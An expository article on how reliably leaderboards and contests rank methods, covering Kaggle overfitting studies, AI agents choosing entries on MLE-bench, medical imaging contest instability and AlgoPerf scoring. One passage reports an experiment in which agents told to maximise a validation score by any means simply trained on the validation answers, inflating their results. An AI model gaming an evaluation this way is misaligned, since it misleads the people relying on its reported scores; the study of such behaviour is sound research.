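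Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed a change to the Ladder called LadderBoot. When a submission improves enough, the server resamples the public cases several times and shows the average score across the resamples instead of the actual score. The added randomness hides small differences between measurements. With too few resamples the score is useless to honest entrants, but with too many an attacker can see the small differences again. In their experiments, LadderBoot compared well with the original Ladder.

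### Little overfitting in 120 contests

These attacks show the worst that feedback can do. Roelofs and colleagues used Kaggle's records to study its effects in practice. They chose 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Together, the contests used five metrics, and the 34 that used plain accuracy allowed the most detailed analysis.

They compared each submission's scores on Kaggle's public and private leaderboards. If Kaggle splits the cases at random, a submission that has not adapted to the public cases should get about the same score on both. Public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are a sign of overfitting.

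To check for overfitting, they first plotted the public accuracy of all submissions against the private accuracy. If teams were mostly overfitting, the public scores would keep rising while the private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 accuracy contests, the two rose together and stayed close. They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. The deviations were larger there, but usually about one percentage point or less, and in one of the most popular contests the private scores were higher than the public ones.

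Finally, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. Small p-values were more common than chance would explain, most so among the top submissions and least so among each team's first submission. That pattern fits mild overfitting. But the calculation assumes that submissions are independent, and many teams use the same software and make similar mistakes. Even a tiny gap also becomes statistically significant with nearly 200,000 test cases, as in one of the contests.

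Averaged over all its submissions, a typical accuracy contest had a gap of less than two percentage points, and public scores were about as likely to be too low as too high. Five contests had larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues looked for the causes in the forums and data descriptions:

| Contest | Public cases | Private cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Split not random |
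| DecMeg2014 (brain recordings) | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people, split not random |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| PadhAI Text Classification | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

A small test set does not always produce a large gap. One contest on recognising objects in photographs had only 300 public test cases and 1,634 submissions, yet it is not among the five. Still, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum, which is about where the rankings in Pavão's experiment became stable.

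A test set of 10,000 cases gives good protection against overfitting. For a program with 80% accuracy, the measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If 1,000 equally good and unrelated programs competed, luck would raise the best score by about 1.3 points. Real submissions resemble one another, so luck tends to raise or lower their scores together and adds less to the best one. A determined attacker with 1,000 submissions could gain about 7 points by the coin-flip method, but ordinary entrants are trying to build good programs.

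Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, which is that a team in effect runs the Ladder on itself when it checks the leaderboard only to see whether a new idea is clearly better than the last one.

Roelofs and colleagues also question whether common precautions, such as limiting the reuse of test sets, make machine learning more reliable. Their data cannot settle this because Kaggle already takes such precautions. It limits how often teams can submit, and every entrant knows that the private leaderboard decides the prizes. The contests show that overfitting is mild under these conditions, but not what would happen if the public score decided who won.

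Mild overfitting can be enough to change the winner. Roelofs and colleagues studied scores rather than ranks because, when many teams are close together, small random differences can cause large changes in rank without any overfitting. That choice suited their question. But if the next ten teams are within half a point of the public leader, overfitting by half a point matters a great deal in judging whether the leader is really the best.

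### When the private data are different

In their study of 15 years of Kaggle, Bönisch and Losaria report an average difference between public and private scores of roughly 5 to 10%, with far larger differences in several contests. These results seem at first to conflict with the earlier findings.

Most of the disagreement comes from how they measure the gap between public and private scores. They take the absolute difference between each entrant's two scores, divide it by the range of all public scores in the contest, and average the results. If public scores run from 0.50 to 0.90, an entrant with 0.85 in public and 0.82 in private has a difference of 0.03/0.40, or 7.5%, although the accuracy fell by only three points. Because the differences are absolute, a lucky rise also counts as much as a fall, so the average would be above zero even if nobody had overfitted. Roelofs and colleagues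 let rises and falls cancel out. Both sets of figures can therefore be right, but only those from Roelofs and colleagues are meant to isolate overfitting.

The three contests that Bönisch and Losaria discuss in most detail had different problems:

- **Optiver.** Entrants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of shares. Public scores became almost perfect, but the private scores came from real trading after the deadline and improved only slightly.
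- **M5 Forecasting.** Entrants forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, and many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. This raised their public scores, but in June 2016 the pattern broke. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, and others who had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.
- **RSNA-MICCAI Brain Tumor.** Entrants predicted a genetic feature of tumours from brain scans. There were only about 310 samples, and scores were hardly better than random guessing.

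The main problem in the brain tumour contest was that it had too few cases. In the other two contests, the private data came from a later period, so the gap reflects both overfitting and a shift in the data. Overfitting makes a program do worse on new cases of the same kind, while a shift brings cases of a different kind, on which even a program that nobody has tuned to the public leaderboard can do worse.

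A larger public test set reduces overfitting but doesn't fix a shift in the data. In M5, more sales figures from May would not have shown what would happen in June. Each team's first submission can help distinguish the two problems, because the team made it without leaderboard feedback. If first submissions drop as much as later ones between the public and private scores, the data have probably shifted. If only the later ones drop, overfitting is the more likely cause. M5 had both problems, since the public score encouraged teams to use a multiplier that worked only in the public period.

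Organisers sometimes create a shift on purpose. *A Large Multi-Target Dataset of Common Bengali Handwritten Graphemes* (Alam, Reasat et al., 2020) describes a contest on reading Bengali handwriting. Bengali combines letters and accents into so many written units that nobody could collect examples of them all. The organisers wanted programs that could read units missing from their training data, so they left the uncommon units out of the training set and put 88.4% of them in the private test set.

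The contest drew 2,059 teams. The top ten had public scores between 0.984 and 0.996, but their private scores were all lower, between 0.954 and 0.976. With almost 100,000 public cases, chance and ordinary overfitting could hardly explain drops of two to four points for all ten. The winner's score fell least, by 1.9 points. For unfamiliar units, the winning program used a separate method that converted the handwriting into something like a printed font before reading it. The team with the best public score of the ten came second.

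Here the private leaderboard was better than the public one because it tested more of what the organisers wanted, a reason unrelated to feedback. There were also signs of overfitting. Alam and colleagues found that several teams had unknowingly ranked near the top of the private leaderboard, then fell back as they tuned their programs to the public score.

### AI agents choosing their own final entry

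AI agents are now tested on past Kaggle contests, 75 of which make up the benchmark MLE-bench. In each contest, an agent writes and trains programs, submits one, and gets a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the contests after 48 hours of work on each. A 2025 system in its comparison won medals in 29.3%. The comparison leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set, as the benchmark's official leaderboard does.

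An agent may produce hundreds of candidate programs in one contest. It usually scores them on validation data, a part of the training data that it sets aside, and submits the one with the highest score. This choice can go wrong in the same way as a human team's, but the agent makes far more attempts.

Researchers estimate how much an agent's choice of candidate hurts its results by comparing it with an "oracle" that submits whichever candidate did best on the hidden test. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that the oracle's medal rate across runs was 9 to 13 percentage points higher. In *AIRA2*, a 2026 study from Meta, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues investigated why, running their agent three times on each of 30 of the MLE-bench contests.

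In the earlier systems, agents had tested their own programs, often on a new random split of the data each time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead split the training data once, before the search began. The agent could train on 80% of it. A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, and the last 10% served only to choose the final entry. The agent never saw the answers for either of these smaller parts. The table gives the agent's average percentile among the human entrants on the original leaderboards, where 100 is first place:

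| How the system scored candidates | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent's own tests | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By fixed, hidden tests | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agent gained nothing from two more days of work when it used its own tests, but it kept improving with fixed tests, even with less training data. The oracle was now only about 4 percentile points better, or about 40 places in a contest with 1,000 entrants.

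Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that the main cause of the lack of progress was noise, rather than the overfitting that earlier researchers had blamed. A mediocre program could get an easy split and look better than a good one. Sometimes a bug in the agent's testing code also produced a perfect score, which no later candidate could beat. If the agent had been memorising quirks of the validation data, choosing the final entry on the untouched 10% should have worked much better than choosing it on the 10% used during the search, but it made almost no difference.

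Testing every candidate on the same cases removes much of this noise. Suppose two programs are each 80% accurate and disagree on 5% of cases. If the agent tests them on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Testing both on the same 1,000 cases reduces it to 0.7 points, because cases that both programs get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference.

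The remaining 4 points probably overstate what a better method of choosing could gain. The oracle picks the highest test score among many candidates, so part of its advantage is luck on the test set, which no agent could reproduce on new data. The loss can also be larger elsewhere. In one 2025 contest between AI agents, for example, public and hidden scores did not match. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more computing time.

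Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, measured how much an agent's validation score overstates its performance. This differs from the loss relative to the oracle, because the best candidate can still rank first when every candidate's score is two points too high. The researchers gave agents based on Claude eight standard machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, and kept a final set of cases that the agents never used.

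One experiment used an even stricter version of the Ladder. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million histories were possible by the seventh improvement, so the agent could learn at most about 24 bits of information from the validation data. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on the final cases by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points. On all eight tasks, agents with this minimal feedback did as well on the final cases as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The exact scores that Kaggle shows may therefore be less useful than they seem, at least to agents like these.

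Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents overfit so little because good solutions can be described briefly. They had one agent summarise a successful program in 32 tokens, a few dozen words at most, and gave the summary to a fresh agent without access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's program did about as well as the original or better. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation cases. Human entrants may overfit little for the same reason, since their winning ideas often consist of a choice of model and a few settings.

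The agents worked on well-known tasks, such as recognising the photographs in ImageNet, so they may have already learned in training what works on them. That would also make short summaries unusually effective. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have memorised some of the validation data, and they recommend repeating the test on data collected after the models were trained.

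They also showed that the same agents can overfit badly. When they gave agents the validation cases with the answers and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, many simply trained on those cases. At 38 of the 102 points they checked, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the final cases. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. Organisers could test a suspicious entry the same way, by asking whether someone with only a short description of the method can match its score.

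## Medical imaging contests: how often the winner changes

Medical imaging contests rarely have the 10,000 test cases that keep the effects of chance and overfitting small, because experts usually have to mark up every scan by hand. In *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues identified 150 biomedical image analysis contests held up to the end of 2016. These contests contained 549 tasks, and the median task had only 20 test cases.

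About 70% of the tasks were segmentation tasks, in which a program marks the pixels that belong to a structure such as an organ or tumour. To see how easily the rankings could change, Maier-Hein and colleagues asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation contests from 2015 for every entry's score on every test case. Thirteen supplied them. The researchers excluded unsuitable tasks, mostly those with fewer than three entries or only one test case, which left 56.

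The researchers ranked the entries in each task by their average score on one metric, the most common method at the time, and then changed one element at a time. In their results, "winner" means the entry that came first under this standard method, which may not have won the prize.

### One stray pixel

Nearly all segmentation contests use the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the pixels a program marks (*P*) and the pixels in the expert's reference (*T*):

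Dice = 2 × |*P* ∩ *T*| / (|*P*| + |*T*|)

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Almost half also use the Hausdorff distance, which measures the worst error. The organisers find the distance from every pixel in *P* to the nearest pixel in *T*, do the same from *T* to *P*, and take the largest of all these distances, so lower is better. A variant called HD95 uses the 95th percentile in each direction instead of the maximum, which ignores the worst 5% of pixels.

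Suppose an organ fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels. Entry A marks all 100 pixels but also marks one stray pixel, 30 pixels away from the organ. Entry B marks no stray pixels but misses two columns along one edge, so it finds only 80 of the 100.

| | Dice | Hausdorff distance | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 0.995 | 30 | 0 |
| Entry B | 0.889 | 2 | 2 |

Entry B wins by the Hausdorff distance because its worst error is two pixels and A's is 30. Entry A wins by HD95 because its stray pixel is less than 1% of what it marked and is excluded, while the outer column that B missed is 10% of the organ and still counts.

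Maier-Hein and colleagues ranked the entries in the 2015 tasks by both the Hausdorff distance and its 95th-percentile version, HD95. In one task, the entry that came tenth and last by the Hausdorff distance came first by HD95.

HD95 gives a better idea of how useful a program will be if a simple clean-up step can delete stray pixels, but the original Hausdorff distance is better if a stray mark could send a surgeon looking for a second tumour. Organisers therefore need to explain their choice, yet they gave no reason for their metrics in 77% of all the tasks.

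Using several metrics does not help if they measure the same thing. Intersection over union always ranks two outlines of the same structure in the same order as Dice, so a ranking that uses both largely counts overlap twice. According to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, the organizers of three of the 138 contests analyzed had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric.

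### Different patients, different annotators

To test the effect of chance, Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled each task's test cases 1,000 times with the bootstrap. The winner's place was stable in only 21% of tasks when they ranked algorithms by Dice, 11% when they ranked by the Hausdorff distance, and 9% when they ranked by HD95.

These figures look worse than they are, because they seem to count only tasks in which the winner stayed first in every redraw. A winner that led the runner-up by three standard errors would easily pass the usual significance test. It would still lose about one redraw in 740, so it would have only a 26% chance of staying first in all 1,000.

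The number of serious rivals a winner had varied between tasks. In the median task, 15% of the other teams came first by Dice in at least 1% of redraws, which would be one or two rivals in a contest with ten teams. In the least stable tasks, all the other teams came first that often.

Leaving out one patient could sometimes change the winner. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the researchers had left out a single test case.

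The ranking can also depend on which expert's annotation is used as the reference, because experts disagree about where a structure ends. Four of the tasks had separate annotations from several experts, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of experts. The ranking of entries changed in 15% of these comparisons with Dice scores, 46% with the Hausdorff distance and 62% with HD95. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was always at least 0.78 with Dice scores, but it fell as low as −0.02 with the Hausdorff distance, which means that the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

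This evidence is much weaker than the bootstrap results. Ten of the 13 comparisons came from a single task with five experts, and the percentages count any change in the order, not only a change of winner. The difference between the metrics is still plausible, because if two experts draw a border slightly differently, the overlap changes little but the most distant pixel may change completely.

### Average first or rank first

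Organisers can average each entry's scores across patients and then rank the entries, or rank the entries on each patient and then average the ranks. The table shows three entries' Dice scores for each patient, with their ranks in brackets.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 0.91 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.92 (1) | 0.60 (3) | 0.83 | 1.50 |
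| Entry B | 0.90 (2) | 0.89 (2) | 0.91 (2) | 0.86 (1) | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Entry C | 0.80 (3) | 0.81 (3) | 0.79 (3) | 0.80 (2) | 0.80 | 2.75 |

Algorithm A is slightly better than algorithm B on three patients and much worse on the fourth. B wins if the organisers average the scores before ranking, but A wins if they rank the algorithms on each patient first, because that discards the size of the differences.

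Maier-Hein and colleagues tried both averaging scores before ranking and ranking before averaging on the same bootstrap samples. The winner kept first place more often when they averaged first, and also when they used the mean instead of the median. A likely reason is that ranks exaggerate tiny differences. If a second expert's annotation lowered A's score on patient 1 from 0.91 to 0.89, A's average score would barely change, but A and B would swap average ranks and B would win under both methods.

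An average rank also depends on who else enters. Suppose two weak entries join this contest and score 0.70 and 0.65 on every patient. A drops to fifth on patient 4, its average rank worsens to 2.00, and B wins with 1.75, although A's and B's scores haven't changed. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes a July 2026 report in which the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on dental scans, describe this as a key limitation of their own ranking. They had counted only each team's latest submission, partly to stop one group from influencing the ranks with several entries, but later found that a group had probably got around the rule by using multiple accounts.

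A more stable method isn't necessarily better. A hospital that can't tolerate a failure like A's on patient 4 should prefer average scores, while one where a radiologist checks every outline might prefer A, which needs slightly less correction on most patients.

Organisers who average first can either calculate Dice for each image and average the results, or pool the pixels from all the images and calculate Dice once, which gives large structures more weight. *MedSegBenchmarker* (2026) compared these two methods for 10 or 11 types of neural network on three data sets, each at two image sizes. The top-ranked network differed between the two methods in three of the six comparisons, although the correlation between the rankings was never below 0.93.

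### Leaving out the hardest patients

If organisers average each team's scores before ranking the teams, and ignore missing results, a team can improve its rank by withholding its poor results. Suppose a program scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 on five patients, an average of 0.72, and a rival scores 0.8 on all five. If the first team submits nothing for the last patient, its average rises to 0.85 and it wins.

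A team can withhold its worst results without knowing the correct answers, because a very bad outline is often obvious by eye. Maier-Hein and colleagues simulated this tactic by removing every result with a Dice score below 0.5 from one entry at a time. Of the 419 entries that had not won, 25% would have come first. In 9% of the 56 tasks, any team could have won this way.

The simulation shows that teams could have cheated, not that any did. But missing results were common. Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) found in *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* that 17% of 445 algorithms in the 2015 tasks lacked results for some test cases. Those algorithms lacked results for 16% of cases on average, and one lacked them for 73%. A team whose program crashes on difficult scans would get the same unfair advantage as a team that hides its failures.

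The remedy is to give each missing result the worst possible score. With a zero for the missing patient, the first team's average would be 0.68. Choosing the worst score is easy with Dice, where it is zero, but harder with the Hausdorff distance, which has no natural worst value, so organisers have to set one in advance. If they instead rank the teams on each patient before combining the ranks, they can put a missing result last on that patient, which is one advantage of this less stable method. For 82% of the 549 tasks, organisers gave no information about how they handled missing results.

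### What an unstable winner means

Wiesenfarth and colleagues simulated two contests with five algorithms and 50 test cases each. In the first, the best algorithm always scored between 0.9 and 1, the next between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on, so their scores never overlapped. In the second, all the scores came from the same distribution, so any differences between the algorithms were due to chance. Both contests produced the same final ranking. When the researchers ranked the algorithms again on bootstrap samples of the test cases, the order never changed in the first contest but varied widely in the second.

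In the random contest, the ranking was unstable because no algorithm was better than the others. This is harmless if the organisers report a tie, since a user could pick any of the five and do equally well. But if they announce a clear winner, other researchers may copy that team's method and treat it as the standard for comparison.

A ranking can also be unstable because there are too few patients to detect a real difference. Suppose one program is truly 3 points better than another on average, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 points across patients. With 20 patients, the better program would finish behind about 9% of the time. The organisers should still report a tie if they can't tell which program is better.

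The bootstrap is less reliable with so few patients, so Wiesenfarth and colleagues advise caution: a small sample may not represent the patients in a new test set. Significance tests also do not always match the bootstrap results. Maier-Hein and colleagues found tasks in which the winner was significantly better than the runner-up but the ranking was very unstable, and others in which the opposite was true.

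A ranking can also be stable when the metric is a poor choice. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a contest on finding early signs of cancer in the oesophagus. The main metric was the share of alarms that are correct when a program catches 90% of cases. The winner came first on this metric in 60% of bootstrap samples. On another common metric, which averages the share of correct alarms over all alarm thresholds, two other teams between them came first in 98% of samples, and the official winner did so in at most 0.4%. In this contest, the winner depended much more on the choice of metric than on the choice of patients. The organisers chose the main metric because it reflects how doctors would use such a program, which is a better reason to accept the winner than its first place in 60% of samples.

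### Two winners in a surgical contest

HeiChole, a 2019 contest on videos of gallbladder operations, shows how organisers can report a close result. One task was to recognise which of seven phases an operation had reached, such as clipping and cutting or packing the gallbladder into a bag. In *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis*, Wagner, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2021) scored entries by F1, which is the Dice formula applied to video frames instead of pixels. They averaged it over phases and videos so that a short phase counted as much as a long one.

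HIKVision averaged 65.4% and CUHK 65.0%. The organisers declared both teams winners and gave both the prize, because the gap was so small and CUHK had done better on most of the videos. The choice of a single winner would have depended on whether the teams were ranked by average score or by number of videos won.

The test set had only nine videos, three from each of three hospitals. A team called CAMMA submitted two programs after the deadline, and they scored 68.8% and 63.6%. Even that five-point gap was not statistically significant, so the 0.4-point gap between HIKVision and CUHK was far too small to show which was better. The average Kendall's tau between the official and bootstrap rankings was still 0.93, because most of the other entries were far enough apart to keep their places.

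Wagner and colleagues also found that recognition varied by phase, from 82.8% for dissecting the area around the gallbladder's duct and artery to 50.2% for packing the gallbladder into a bag. They suggest that programs confused some phases because surgeons also briefly used the typical instruments, such as scissors or the bag, outside those phases.

The leading programs did best on videos from Salem Hospital and worst on those from Heidelberg University Hospital. The training set had 12 videos from each, but Heidelberg's operations were more difficult. Results for the third hospital, in Sinsheim, were generally in between, even though it contributed no training videos. A difficult operation apparently caused these programs more trouble than an unfamiliar hospital, but three test videos per hospital are too few to be sure.

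In the task of recognising surgical actions, one shared place for all five entries would have described the result better than the leaderboard's ranking from first to fifth. The entries scored between 21.8% and 23.3%, no difference was significant, and the average tau was only 0.66. The programs did little more than report that someone was holding something, which was true 73% of the time.

### Bold numbers in research papers

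Researchers who publish a new method usually compare it with older ones in a table and print the best score in bold. This table is a small leaderboard, but the researchers choose the test data, the rivals and the metrics themselves. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the field's main conference. Of these, 126 were about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 were about segmentation.

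More than 80% of the papers claimed their method was the best, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether its lead over other methods was significant. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01, in accuracy for classification and in Dice for segmentation. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that each claim was false, meaning that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better. They used a Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference for either method. The result can't be higher than 50%, because the claimed winner did have the higher score. For segmentation, the formula is:

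*P*(false) = *T*( √*n* × (*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* *s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>) )

Here *n* is the number of test images, *m* is each method's average Dice score and *s* its standard deviation. *T* is the cumulative Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, and *r* is the correlation between the two methods' scores. A high correlation makes a small lead more convincing, because both methods then tend to score low on the same images and the difference between their scores varies less.

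Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.18, the scores have a correlation of 0.67, and the first method leads by 0.01. The probability that the first method is falsely claimed to be better is about 30% with 62 images and about 4% with 620.

Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers gave enough information for the calculation:

| Estimated probability of a false claim | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
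|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The 86% is the share of classification papers whose claim has more than a 5% probability of being false, so it includes claims that are very likely true, such as one with a 6% probability. The table also sets limits on the expected share of false claims. For classification, that share would be about 19% if every paper were at the bottom of its range (0%, 5% or 30%) and about 38% if every paper were at the top (5%, 30% or 50%). For segmentation, the limits are 9% and 23%.

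The classification claims were less reliable despite the larger test sets. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that each image in a classification test gives only a right or wrong answer, while a segmentation score combines information from thousands of pixels. They estimate that supporting a lead of 0.01 would require at least eight times as many test images in a typical classification paper (about 4,000) and ten times as many in a typical segmentation paper (about 620).

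The main weakness of the study is that papers rarely report how similarly two methods behave, so the researchers had to borrow typical values from other data. For classification, they assumed that both methods were right on the same 67% of images. That figure is impossibly low for two accurate methods. If one is right on 90% of images and the other on 89%, both must be right on at least 79%. In such cases the researchers used the lowest possible value, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real methods tend to share errors, so this assumption makes the claims look less reliable than they are.

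If two methods have accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images and share no errors, the probability of a false claim is about 31%. If both fail on the same 30 images, it is about 23%. The assumption could therefore have inflated the number of classification papers with a probability above 30%, but it matters much less at the 5% threshold. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with higher and lower values and reached the same overall conclusion.

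False claims could be more common than estimated, because the calculation accounts only for chance in the selection of test images. It does not account for researchers who try many versions of their own method on the test set and publish the best, or who put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with.

### Has contest reporting improved?

After the 2018 study, many of the same researchers wrote *BIAS* (2019), a guideline for organisers to report a contest's aims, data, annotations and ranking in a standard form. MICCAI had already tried a similar form for its 2018 contests, requiring organisers to supply at least 90% of 40 essential details before approval. The median proposal supplied all 40, while the median earlier task had reported 53% of them.

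Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, reviewed 249 contests from 2018 to 2023, with 458 tasks. The median test set had grown from 20 cases to 102, or 72 for segmentation. Five times as many cases cut the random error in an average score by more than half. Reporting had improved less evenly:

| Share of tasks that reported | Up to 2016 | 2018 to 2023 |
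|---|---|---|
| The scanner or other recording device | 25% | 57% |
| Ethics approval | 32% | 65% |
| Instructions for annotating the test cases | 34% | 40% |
| How the organisers divided the data | 18% | 19% |

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions. For example, the later one counted only full or sufficient descriptions in the last two rows, so the comparison may understate the progress there. The later study also found that 74% of tasks did not report how much annotators disagreed with one another or with themselves. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a one-point lead is larger than the disagreement between two experts.

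Reinke and colleagues studied the contests' data and did not check how stable the rankings were. Several recent contests have published such checks, with very different results:

- *TriALS* (2026) describes a contest on liver tumours with two tasks, one on CT scans taken with a contrast agent and one on scans without it. The same team led both. With the contrast agent it came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, on every metric and at every test centre, but without it only in most of them.
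- In a contest on eye disease, which *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) describes, the top two places were secure, but places three to nine overlapped too much for their order to mean anything. In a second task, predicting how the disease would develop, no two teams differed significantly. The best score came almost entirely from predicting that patients would stay stable, as most of them did.
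- *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026), on ultrasound scans during labour, compares five ways of ranking the same entries.

These examples show that some organisers now use the tools, but not how many. Organisers with a clear winner may also be more willing to publish the check.

FOMO25, a contest on brain scans, ranked teams in tiers instead of giving each an exact place. In *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026) put teams in the same tier when their results did not differ significantly. They gave missing results the worst possible score. In one of the contest's two tracks, a team called FOMO2JOMO was alone in the top tier.

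The tiers still hide important differences, because they combine three tasks: recognising strokes, outlining tumours and estimating age. A different team came first in each. FOMO2JOMO was fourth at outlining tumours, with an average Dice score of 0.095 compared with 0.261 for the best team. Munk and colleagues write that a team could count as superior only if it outperformed another on all three tasks, but FOMO2JOMO was in a higher tier than three teams that beat it on tumours. They used two-sided tests, so a significant difference in either direction on each task may have been enough. For a hospital that wants a program to outline tumours, the results for that task are a better guide than the overall tiers.

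## AlgoPerf: ranking training methods across many tasks

AlgoPerf, a contest between methods for training neural networks, combined eight tasks into one ranking, compared with three in FOMO25. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, announced the results in August 2024. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps, and the training algorithm determines the size and direction of each step. A better algorithm trains a network to the same quality in less time.

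Researchers have proposed many training algorithms without agreeing on which is best. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to earlier comparisons, which often used weak competing methods or did not fully count the effort of tuning. When MLCommons launched the AlgoPerf contest, it promised to find "the best general-purpose method, measured by an aggregated score". Ten teams submitted 18 entries, of which the organisers could score 15.

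### Eight tasks and two rules for tuning

Each task, which the organisers call a workload, has a data set, a network, a quality target and a time limit. Entrants could change only the training algorithm, and every run used the same type of machine, with eight graphics processors. The targets and limits below come from MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, and the variants from Kasimbeg and colleagues.

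| Task | Network | Target | Time limit | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | DLRM | Loss of 0.1237 | 2.1 hours | Different starting values |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | Similarity of 0.724 | 2.5 hours | Different activation function |
| Classifying photographs | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 17.5 hours | Different starting values |
| Classifying photographs | ViT | 22.7% errors | 21.5 hours | None |
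| Recognising speech | Conformer | 8.6% word errors | 17.0 hours | Changed normalisation |
| Recognising speech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% word errors | 15.4 hours | None |
| Predicting properties of molecules | Graph network | Precision of 0.281 | 5.1 hours | Altered layers |
| Translating text | Transformer | BLEU score of 30.8 | 13.4 hours | Different activation functions |

Entrants knew the eight workloads in advance and could have designed an algorithm that worked only on those. To discourage this, the organisers drew the six variants at random after entries had closed. Entries earned no points for succeeding on a variant, but an entry that failed on one lost its result on the workload that variant was based on.

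Training algorithms have settings, such as the typical size of a step, and the best values differ from task to task. The contest ranked entries separately under two ways of choosing them. Under external tuning, entrants had to supply one list or range of settings for all workloads. The organisers tried five groups of settings on each workload and counted only the fastest run. Under self-tuning, an entry got a single run with a time limit three times as long as under external tuning, and any time it spent searching for good settings counted.

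The organisers repeated the whole procedure five times with different random starting points and took the median time, so an entry had to reach the target in at least three of the five repeats. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues had planned in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) to try 20 groups of settings, but the organisers cut this to five to save computing. Scoring still took about 49,000 hours, or more than five years on a single machine.

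### A quality target instead of a trade-off formula

AlgoPerf's organisers set a target quality in advance and compared only the time each method took to reach it, so they did not need a rate for trading quality against speed like the one in TrackML's formula.

The choice of target and time limit can affect the ranking just as much. A run that stops just short of the target counts the same as one that learned nothing. On ResNet-50, the eventual winner of the external-tuning contest reached the target in at least one repeat but fewer than the three required, so it received no credit for that workload.

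Only Generalized Adam, an entry from Google, reached the ResNet-50 target reliably, and it used 97% of the time allowed. It came third overall, but Kasimbeg and colleagues calculate that it would have come sixth without the ResNet-50 workload.

The times also don't reflect any progress an algorithm makes after reaching the target. Suppose one algorithm gets a classifier down to the target of 22.6% errors in 10 hours and then stops improving, while another takes 11 hours to get there but reaches 20% by hour 15. The first wins, although many users would rather wait for the second.

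The order could also change with a different target. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, 2026) found that two algorithms can swap places as they reduce their step size, usually towards the end of training. An algorithm that leads at an easy target may therefore trail at a harder one.

The organisers also measured quality only on validation data. Dahl and colleagues had proposed targets for both validation and test data, but the organisers dropped the test targets to simplify scoring. The results therefore cannot show whether a network trained with a faster algorithm does equally well on new data.

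### From eight times to one score

To combine the eight workloads, the organisers used a performance profile. For each workload, they divided an entry's time by the fastest entry's time, which gives a ratio *r* of 1 or more. They then chose a limit, such as 1.5, and counted the share of workloads on which the entry's ratio was no higher. The profile is a plot of this share against the limit, and the score is its average height for limits from 1 to 4:

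score = (1/3) × ∫₁⁴ (share of workloads with *r* ≤ *τ*) d*τ*

An entry with a ratio of 2 on a workload gets credit at every limit from 2 to 4, which is two-thirds of the range, so it earns 0.67 points. In general, an entry with a ratio *r* of up to 4 earns (4 − *r*)/3 points, and its score is the average across workloads. The fastest entry on a workload earns 1 point, and one that fails or takes more than four times as long earns none.

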